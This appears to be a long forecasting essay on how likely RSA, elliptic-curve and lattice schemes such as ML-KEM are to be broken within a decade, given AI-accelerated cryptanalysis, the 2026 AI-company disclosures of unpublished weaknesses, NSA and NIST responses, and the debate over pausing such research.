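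In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points to check the path one step at a time. In outline, the attacker guesses a step and combines two curves into a two-dimensional object. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, the object splits back into two curves if the guess is right, and it almost never does if the guess is wrong. At SIKE's smallest size the path has 137 steps with three choices at each, so there are about 2^217 possible paths, but checking each step separately takes at most 411 guesses. The attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

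NIST had advanced SIKE to the next round of its competition earlier that month. The idea behind the scheme was 11 years old, and earlier papers had shown that the extra points weakened some variants, but the estimated work needed to break SIKE's own keys had not been falling steadily. The decisive theorem had been published 25 years earlier. An AI system with broad knowledge of both mathematics and cryptography might find such connections sooner, as Claude did when it combined existing tools to attack HAWK.

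The third round of the competition began in July 2020 with 15 schemes, including SIKE. Two others also failed, Rainbow and GeMSS, both signature schemes based on systems of quadratic equations. Ward Beullens recovered a key for the smallest version of Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop, and other researchers showed that GeMSS fell well short of its claimed security. All seven lattice schemes in that round remain unbroken.

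The failure rate is higher if the count starts with the first round. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted 33 broken schemes among the 69 submissions of 2017. He called a scheme broken if its smallest proposed keys turned out to be weaker than NIST's minimum. Attacks during the first round, which lasted about 13 months, broke 21 of the 33.

Schemes tend to fail early, but older ones can be broken too. Beullens broke Rainbow 17 years after it was introduced in 2005, the same year as LWE.

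### A failure rate and what it depends on

Of the 48 schemes that survived the first round, 12 were broken in the next five years or so. A constant rate of about 6% a year would produce that result. As a rough forecast, the same rate gives each scheme a 45% chance of being broken within ten years.

To add AI, suppose it multiplies the speed of cryptanalysis by the research-acceleration factor, R. Ten calendar years then contain 10 × R years of human progress, and the chance of a break is

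1 − (1 − yearly rate)^(10 × R)

The table applies this formula to five groups of schemes. A group with no breaks would get a rate of zero, which is too optimistic, so the last two rows use half a break instead, which is a common statistical convention.

| Group | Breaks so far | Yearly rate | Ten years, human pace | AI doubles the pace | AI makes it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 NIST submissions | 33 in 6 years | 10% | 66% | 89% | Over 99% |
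| The 48 that survived the first round | 12 in 5 years | 6% | 45% | 70% | Over 99% |
| The 15 in the third round | 3 in 6 years | 3% | 29% | 50% | 97% |
| LWE | None in 21 years | 2% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| RSA, elliptic curves and McEliece | None in a combined 138 years | 0.4% | 4% | 7% | 30% |

At the human pace of research, the ten-year chance of a break ranges from 4% to 66%, depending only on which group a scheme is compared with. Doubling the speed of research changes the chance less than the choice of group does. ML-KEM could reasonably be placed in any of the first four rows, since it entered the competition in 2017, survived the first round, reached the third and is based on LWE.

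The definition of a break also differs between rows. In the first three, a scheme counts as broken if it missed its security target, even if the attack would take too much computation to carry out. The last two include only practical breaks, where an ordinary computer can break the scheme at recommended key sizes. If only practical breaks count, the third round has two, SIKE and Rainbow, and its ten-year figure falls from 29% to 20%.

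The schemes in the last row look safest partly because they were selected for having survived. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a public-key scheme in 1978, the same year McEliece published his, but Adi Shamir broke it in 1982, so it isn't counted among the schemes with decades of study behind them.

This method can be badly wrong. An analyst who extrapolated from the first round in January 2019 would have used a failure rate of about 28% a year and expected about 38 of the 48 survivors to be broken by late 2023. Only 12 were broken, because the first round had removed the weakest designs and the failure rate dropped sharply.

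The same effect applies to the table's last column. If LWE's failure rate keeps falling in inverse proportion to the total study it has received, a century of human-equivalent research in ten years gives a 58% chance of a break instead of 91%. But AI may try approaches that people have not, in which case LWE's 21 years of human study would count for less.

### Bernstein on the risks of ML-KEM

Lattice schemes have lost security gradually, which a simple count of breaks doesn't show. In *Understanding lattice risks*, published on the cr.yp.to blog on June 30, 2026, Bernstein argues that this gradual loss is a reason not to rely on ML-KEM alone. He was opposing a proposal at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, to use ML-KEM in TLS without an elliptic-curve scheme beside it. Bernstein designed the curve behind X25519, the elliptic-curve scheme usually paired with ML-KEM, and a lattice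 scheme that competed with Kyber, the scheme ML-KEM is based on.

A supporter of the proposal wrote that no known attack exploits the module structure of ML-KEM to do better than general lattice attacks. Bernstein replies that each qualification in this sentence leaves out a kind of failure that has already happened. For example, general attacks keep improving. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice scheme of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations, but later papers each cut a few bits from that estimate, and together they showed it was far too high. Papers in October and December 2025 claimed further savings.

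He adds that the supporter's claim is false even with its qualifications. A February 2026 paper reports that exploiting ML-KEM's module structure reduces the work needed to attack it by a few bits.

The supporter also cited a proof that links random Module-LWE keys to the hardest cases of a lattice problem. Bernstein answers that this proof applies only to much larger schemes. For FrodoKEM's simpler kind of lattice, the most careful published version of the proof needs a dimension above 10,000, whereas ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024.

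A scheme can also be open to attack even when a proof relates its security to the mathematical problem it is based on. Bernstein showed that if people sent 2^40 messages to a single FrodoKEM-640 key, an attacker could decrypt one of them with a large computation that is feasible today. FrodoKEM's designers then changed the scheme.

The essay gives no probability or date for a break, and its examples suggest a slow decline. ML-KEM-768 has 182 bits of security against ordinary computers by the core-SVP estimate. If each paper cumulatively reduced that by three bits, it would take 34 papers to reach 80 bits. AI could produce such papers faster, but users would see the estimates falling, which is a warning that SIKE's users did not have.

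Bernstein's remedy is to keep the elliptic-curve layer alongside ML-KEM, however fast lattices weaken. The layer adds very little to the size of a connection, and it protects against faulty ML-KEM software as well as new mathematical attacks. Vought, by contrast, treats such hybrids as a temporary measure, while the Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages them.

Matthew Green is more hopeful about what AI will do to the new schemes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is still choosing its post-quantum schemes. If the schemes survive AI-assisted attacks, cryptographers will have better grounds to trust them. His argument holds only if the attacks come before most of the migration is complete.

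### Buterin's two years

In October 2026, Vitalik Buterin said he saw a good chance that AI mathematics would deal "serious hits" to the concrete security of lattices within two years, according to The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026). His warning is often reported as a prediction that AI will break cryptography in that time, but concrete security, the work an attack needs at real key sizes, can fall a long way before a practical break.

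CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* quotes a stronger claim by Buterin. If AI delivers 50 years of mathematical progress in two years, he finds it very plausible that attacks on lattices will improve as much as factoring did between the naive methods and the number field sieve. He notes that RSA keys have to be nearly 400 bytes long instead of 64 because of such improvements.

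The figure of 64 bytes, or 512 bits, fits a simple factoring method that takes about the fourth root of N steps. For a 2,048-bit number, that would be 2^512 operations, compared with 2^117 for the sieve, so the exponent fell by a factor of 4.4. The same proportional fall would take ML-KEM-1024 from 256 bits of security to about 58, and ten ordinary machines could then break it in about a year. In the EnQuanta model, this would be a dimension-collapse fraction of 0.77.

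Fifty years of progress in two years means a research-acceleration factor of 25. That is slightly above the speed in the fifth year of the model's fastest track, and far above the doubling that METR measured in AI research at Anthropic. The conditional prediction could therefore be right even if no such acceleration happens by October 2028.

The evidence on the milder prediction is weak so far. Anthropic's quantum algorithm appeared less than two months after Buterin's post, but it did not change concrete security.

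Buterin was responding to Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who had warned that ECDSA might be broken before quantum computers are ready. ECDSA is the elliptic-curve signature scheme that cryptocurrencies use. In Drake's worst case, the break would come within months. Both advised people not to panic, and Buterin said he had lost more money to botched migrations than to hackers.

An AI-assisted attack in 2028 would come before cryptocurrencies could replace their signatures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that a migration begun promptly in 2026 would finish between about 2029 and 2031. That would be soon enough for a quantum computer in 2035.

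### Guillemet's reply

Charles Guillemet of Ledger answered Drake and Buterin on October 9. According to iProUP's *Experto en seguridad cripto le responde a Vitalik Buterin* (2026), he saw no evidence that anyone could break ECDSA within months. One of the new AI results he discussed, a faster method of multiplying whole numbers, lowers an exponent in the running time by 2^−182, which makes no measurable difference for any number a computer can store.

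Guillemet also objected to distrusting every scheme until someone proves it unbreakable. He said the hash-based signatures that Buterin prefers would fail that standard too. He is right, but hash-based signatures carry less risk because hash functions have much less mathematical structure for AI to exploit.

In November Guillemet went further and predicted that no attack on an ordinary computer will ever break RSA or elliptic curves at the sizes people use. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that he did so despite having heard rumours of breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE. One published attack could disprove the prediction, but it has no end date, so the passage of time can't confirm it. It is also unclear which key sizes the prediction covers, because some old devices still use 1,024-bit RSA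 keys, which a wealthy attacker might be able to factor.

### Aaronson's changing view

In December 2025, Scott Aaronson was thinking mainly about hardware. He wrote in *My Christmas gift* (Aaronson, 2025) that the year's experiments had led him to take companies' plans for quantum computers in 2028 or 2029 more seriously. On October 9, 2026, after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, he wrote in an update collected in *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications.

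On November 25 he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies had results that would break some cryptography now in use. He cited several reliable sources but was much less sure what the results were. He did not give a date or name a scheme. According to Infobae, he later added that the results he considered nearly certain were far weaker than a fast factoring method.

Two days later he predicted more specifically that the companies would soon release a major theoretical advance in cryptanalysis that would not put deployed systems in imminent danger. Anthropic's lattice papers, published on November 30, fit that description. This is the only one of these personal predictions that events have clearly confirmed, but Aaronson had said he was relying on specific information. Its success shows that he had good sources, but is little guide to how well he can forecast discoveries that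 nobody has made yet.

The broader claim of November 25 is still unresolved. thezvi thinks many readers misread it as a report that someone had already cracked widely used encryption. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found weaknesses they had not published, but no public attack has broken a deployed public-key scheme.

### Prizes and forecasting questions

A prize for breaking a scheme is close to a public bet, and its rules are usually stricter than the wording of a personal prediction. RSA Laboratories offered $200,000 for factoring the number RSA-2048, but nobody had won when the company ended the contest in 2007. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE, which Castryck and Decru's attack broke in minutes.

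Metaculus has a question on when a quantum computer will first factor one of the RSA challenge numbers. The smallest of these has only 330 bits, so the question could resolve years before anyone can break RSA-2048. Results from ordinary computers, which have already factored many of the numbers, don't count. A question about AI-assisted cryptanalysis would need a specific scheme and key size, a published factor or recovered key as proof, and a rule on whether quantum computers count.

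Even a well-worded market would be a poor way to detect secret breaks. Someone who could privately factor RSA-2048 could gain far more by reading messages or forging signatures than by collecting a prize, and claiming the prize would prompt people to change their keys.

### Combining the estimates for RSA

Guillemet's prediction is compatible with the expert survey because he excludes quantum computers and the survey covers only them. Anyone who needs to keep data secret is exposed to a break by either route. If the two routes are independent, the survey's lower figure of 28% and the 4% from the failure-rate table combine to a chance of about 31% over ten years. The survey's upper figure of 49% and the 30% for tenfold faster research combine to about 64%.

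If Guillemet is right, the chance of an attack by an ordinary computer is zero, which would lower the first total by three points and the second by 15. At the human pace of research, the disagreement about ordinary computers therefore matters much less than the disagreement among quantum experts. It becomes important only if AI makes cryptanalysis many times faster.

No similar calculation is possible for ML-KEM, because the surveys do not cover lattices and the failure rates range from 21% to over 99%, depending on the comparison group and AI's speed. Buterin's two-year deadline is the nearest test, but he did not say how many bits would count as a serious hit. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits of security to a single attack. If the estimate for ML-KEM-768 fell by that much before October 2028, few people would dispute that he was right, although the scheme would still have about 140 bits by the core-SVP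 estimate.

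## Undisclosed findings and official warnings

Failure rates and scenario models rely on published attacks, but whoever finds a practical break first may keep it secret. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company named the schemes or published the methods. US agencies had already called for a faster move to post-quantum schemes, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Many commentators suspect that the weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves, mostly because of one list in an official advisory.

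### How secrecy distorts a forecast

Academics who break a scheme usually gain by publishing quickly, but an intelligence agency gains by staying silent because its targets would otherwise change their keys. In 1974 designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack symmetric ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique about 16 years later, anyone who judged ciphers by the open literature overestimated the security of some of them.

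Secrecy makes a scheme's record less reassuring. LWE has gone 21 years without a published practical break, and from that the failure-rate method gave a 21% chance of one in the next ten years. If every discoverer kept an attack secret for five years, the last five years would be no evidence of security. Only the first 16 years would count, and the ten-year chance would rise to 27%. There would also be a 15% chance that someone already had an attack.

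Encrypted secrets are at risk from the date an adversary first achieves a practical break, whether or not the public hears of it. A forecast of the first published break therefore gives a date that is too late by however long the discoverer stays silent.

The AI results published in 2026 are also a biased sample. Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK, seven-round AES and structured lattices, none of which endangered keys in use, but both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their findings about cryptography that people rely on. The absence of a published AI attack on a widely used scheme therefore partly reflects what the companies chose to release. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot use these findings to estimate the research-acceleration factor.

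### The announcements of December 2 to 5

On December 2, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called recent discoveries by AI companies, together with potential advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It advised owners to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once.

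The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) published a *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

The NSA's warning and the joint assessment are compatible. The NSA's warning covered AI and quantum computing together and addressed organisations that must keep secrets for decades. The joint assessment concerned AI alone, and its wording allows for an immediate threat limited to a few targets. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests one such threat, an attack so expensive that few organisations could run it.

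Late that evening, eight technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the call to migrate. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which also signed, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

On December 3, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards after reviewing Anthropic's research and announced that it would retire older schemes sooner, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It gave no new dates. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no algorithms and that its statement of confidence seemed to cover only Anthropic's published lattice work, not the private disclosures.

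Anthropic and OpenAI provided some of the missing information in a statement on December 5. They wrote that they had found the weaknesses separately, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also confirmed that the government's December 2 announcement referred to these findings, which are unrelated to the lattice papers of November 30.

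This ruled out official worry about the lattice result, one of two explanations that the investor Nic Carter had offered on December 2, as The Block reported. His other explanation, a faster way to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers, is still possible. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a security executive said that a rumour about RSA-2048 had probably prompted the advisory. The rumour may have affected the timing, but the agencies also had real discoveries to respond to.

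### NIST's revised schedule

NIST had settled its existing schedule only five weeks earlier, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes at every approved key size after 2030, which means they remain usable but their users accept a known risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

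Both dates now look likely to move earlier. NIST also wants to reassess how long the older schemes will give adequate protection, which is the Z in Mosca's inequality. The announcement shows that NIST expects a shorter safe period than it did in October, but how much shorter will be unclear until it publishes the result.

Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. New national security equipment must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

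### Press reports about the findings

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the strongest confirmation from outside the United States. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, he told the Financial Times, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He also said there was no immediate danger.

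The same newspaper reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this kind of research, except in small teams coordinating closely with the agency. The New York Times also reported a request to suspend the work. The companies' statement did not mention such a request, and the NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). AFP, in its December 6 report, took the statement to mean that the companies were continuing their tests.

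The Information reported on November 30, as quoted by int08h, that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. He listed factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, so the instruction doesn't indicate which scheme has the weakness.

The Financial Times has also reported that the discovery does not affect RSA, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). But Prince advised people to assume that it affects both RSA and elliptic curves. His advice may just be cautious, but neither the companies nor the agencies have publicly said that RSA is unaffected.

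Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described the elliptic curve P-256 as broken. Soghoian notes Schneier's caveat that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken when an attack beats its claimed security by any meaningful amount, even if the attack is impractical to run.

### Guessing from the NSA's list

Most of the case against 256-bit curves comes from a list in the NSA's advisory. The agency told system owners to look for algorithms that are on neither of its approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. Its examples were elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the signature schemes DSA and EdDSA, some old Diffie–Hellman groups, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. It did not list RSA, and it accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps.

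Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a leap in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned no such leap.

However, the NSA may simply have copied the list from its existing rules. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems anyway. CNSA 1.0, which dates from 2015, already left out P-256. Copying the rules into the advisory would have produced much the same list whichever scheme had the weakness.

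Wang takes the 2015 omission as a clue that the NSA already knew of an expensive attack on 256-bit curves, and that AI has now rediscovered it. If so, the first practical break came at least 11 years before the public warning. But CNSA 1.0 covers information up to top secret, so the agency may have wanted a larger security margin for all of it. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new is weak evidence against the theory, since officials who had kept such an attack secret might say the same.

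Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, separately reported in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it understood someone had made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key scheme with ordinary computers. It had not learned the details and does not name the scheme. For planning purposes, its engineers assume that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a scheme.

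The next table shows how much the size of the weakness would matter. The times assume a billion machines, each doing a billion operations a second. The last column applies the same proportional cut in bits of security to P-384.

| Work left for a 256-bit curve | Time needed | Work left for P-384 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128, no weakness | 11 trillion years | 2^192 |
| 2^120 | 42 billion years | 2^180 |
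| 2^100 | 40,000 years | 2^150 |
| 2^90 | 39 years | 2^135 |
| 2^80 | 14 days | 2^120 |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in every row except the first, but only the last row is close to a practical break. P-384 would remain a reasonable stopgap in every row. So even if the NSA's advice does concern a weakness in elliptic curves, it doesn't show how large that weakness is.

### How far to update on a warning without details

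Counting each commentator as independent evidence would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that 256-bit curves have a serious weakness, and considers the NSA's list three times as likely if they do. That raises the chance to 25%. If four commentators draw the same conclusion from that list and the forecaster multiplies the odds by three for each of them, the chance rises to 90%, even though none of them added new information. Schneier's source may be independent of the list, so it deserves separate weight.

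The companies' actions on their own systems are more informative, because they know the details and migration is expensive. They moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the risk seriously but don't expect disaster within weeks. They may have other motives, such as setting an example for customers, but a minor theoretical improvement would hardly justify the disruption.

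Forecasters should now treat it as established that AI has found unpublished weaknesses in cryptography that people use. It is still unknown whether these amount to a practical break. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

The failure-rate method gave RSA, elliptic curves and McEliece a 4% chance each of a practical break by ordinary computers within ten years, assuming research continues at a human pace. If a forecaster also assigned a 25% chance that the hidden weakness concerns 256-bit curves and leads to such a break within the decade, the estimate for those curves would rise from 4% to 28%. A 10% chance would raise it to 14%. Both are large increases, but a break would still be less likely than not.

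The estimate for RSA should rise less if the Financial Times is right. The warnings are no reason to change estimates of when quantum hardware will be ready, because they report no new hardware. The companies' assurance about ML-KEM covers only what they have found so far. The discoveries are still a reason to expect faster research on every scheme, since two companies made progress against some of the cryptography people already depend on.

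### The dispute over pausing research

The argument for restricting research is strongest while most systems still use the older schemes. A published method would help attackers immediately, whereas defenders need months or years to replace keys, certificates and devices. Keeping the work in small teams also leaves fewer people and computers that someone could steal it from. CBS News raises the risk of theft, noting that AI companies have proved vulnerable to hackers.

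Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on December 4 that researchers should disclose their findings carefully but should not slow their work, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their defence. They added that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

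Separate teams had already made similar advances on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, HAWK and seven-round AES at about the same time, which supports Goldwasser on this point. If a weakness in a deployed scheme takes as few resources to find as the one in HAWK, a pause at two companies may delay its rediscovery by months rather than years.

The warnings reveal that a mathematical weakness exists somewhere in widely used cryptography, which may attract rival researchers, as Google's announcement of its secret quantum circuits did. Officials could hardly have avoided this, since they had to give organisations a reason to hurry.

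Soghoian objects to letting intelligence agencies decide what to keep secret. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that endangers everyone else. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide when to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

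Secrecy also makes it harder to respond in proportion. After Anthropic published its lattice papers, outside cryptographers could calculate that the attack was useless at real key sizes. Nobody can do that publicly for the withheld findings. Soghoian warns that panic could lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down. Writing about the rumours that preceded the lattice papers, Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that people should have waited for an orderly disclosure. Waiting is easier when disclosure has a date, and the companies have given none for the December findings.

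Temporarily withholding an attack method is easier to defend than halting the search for attacks. Withholding gives users time to migrate, while a halt would reduce scrutiny of the new schemes, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, just as governments and businesses come to depend on them. The AI companies have largely chosen to withhold. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards also block outside cryptographers, they will slow defensive research too.

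### Why migration is still the advice

Anthropic's lattice papers lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but Anthropic, NIST and the Cryptography Incident Review Group all advise organisations to keep moving to both standards. According to Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio of the review group told Fortune that companies that stopped migrating would still rely on RSA and similar schemes, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

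The December findings widen the gap because they add a second threat to some older schemes but do not affect the post-quantum standards. Valsorda finds the lattice papers reassuring because they show that AI companies are testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found nothing worse. Published results alone would be weak support for that inference, but the companies' December 5 assurance also covers the findings they withheld.

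For key exchange, a system can avoid choosing between an older scheme and a post-quantum one by using a hybrid of both, which fails only if both are broken. The NSA used to oppose hybrids but now accepts the combination of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 where a system needs one, probably because so much software already supports it. If X25519 has the 31% chance of a break within ten years calculated earlier for RSA at the human pace of research, and ML-KEM has LWE's 21%, the chance that both fail is about 7%, provided the breaks are independent. With research ten times faster and the survey's higher quantum estimate, the chances rise to 64% for X25519, 91% for ML-KEM and 58% for both, so the hybrid is still safer than either scheme alone, but by much less.

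Digital signatures are harder to replace than encryption. Mozilla reports that post-quantum encryption already protects 52% of the secure connections Firefox starts, but no publicly trusted authority yet issues post-quantum certificates for websites. Even after a website adds a safe certificate, a forger can attack any old key that browsers still trust. Until everyone can remove those keys, the available stopgaps are larger RSA keys and the P-384 elliptic curve.
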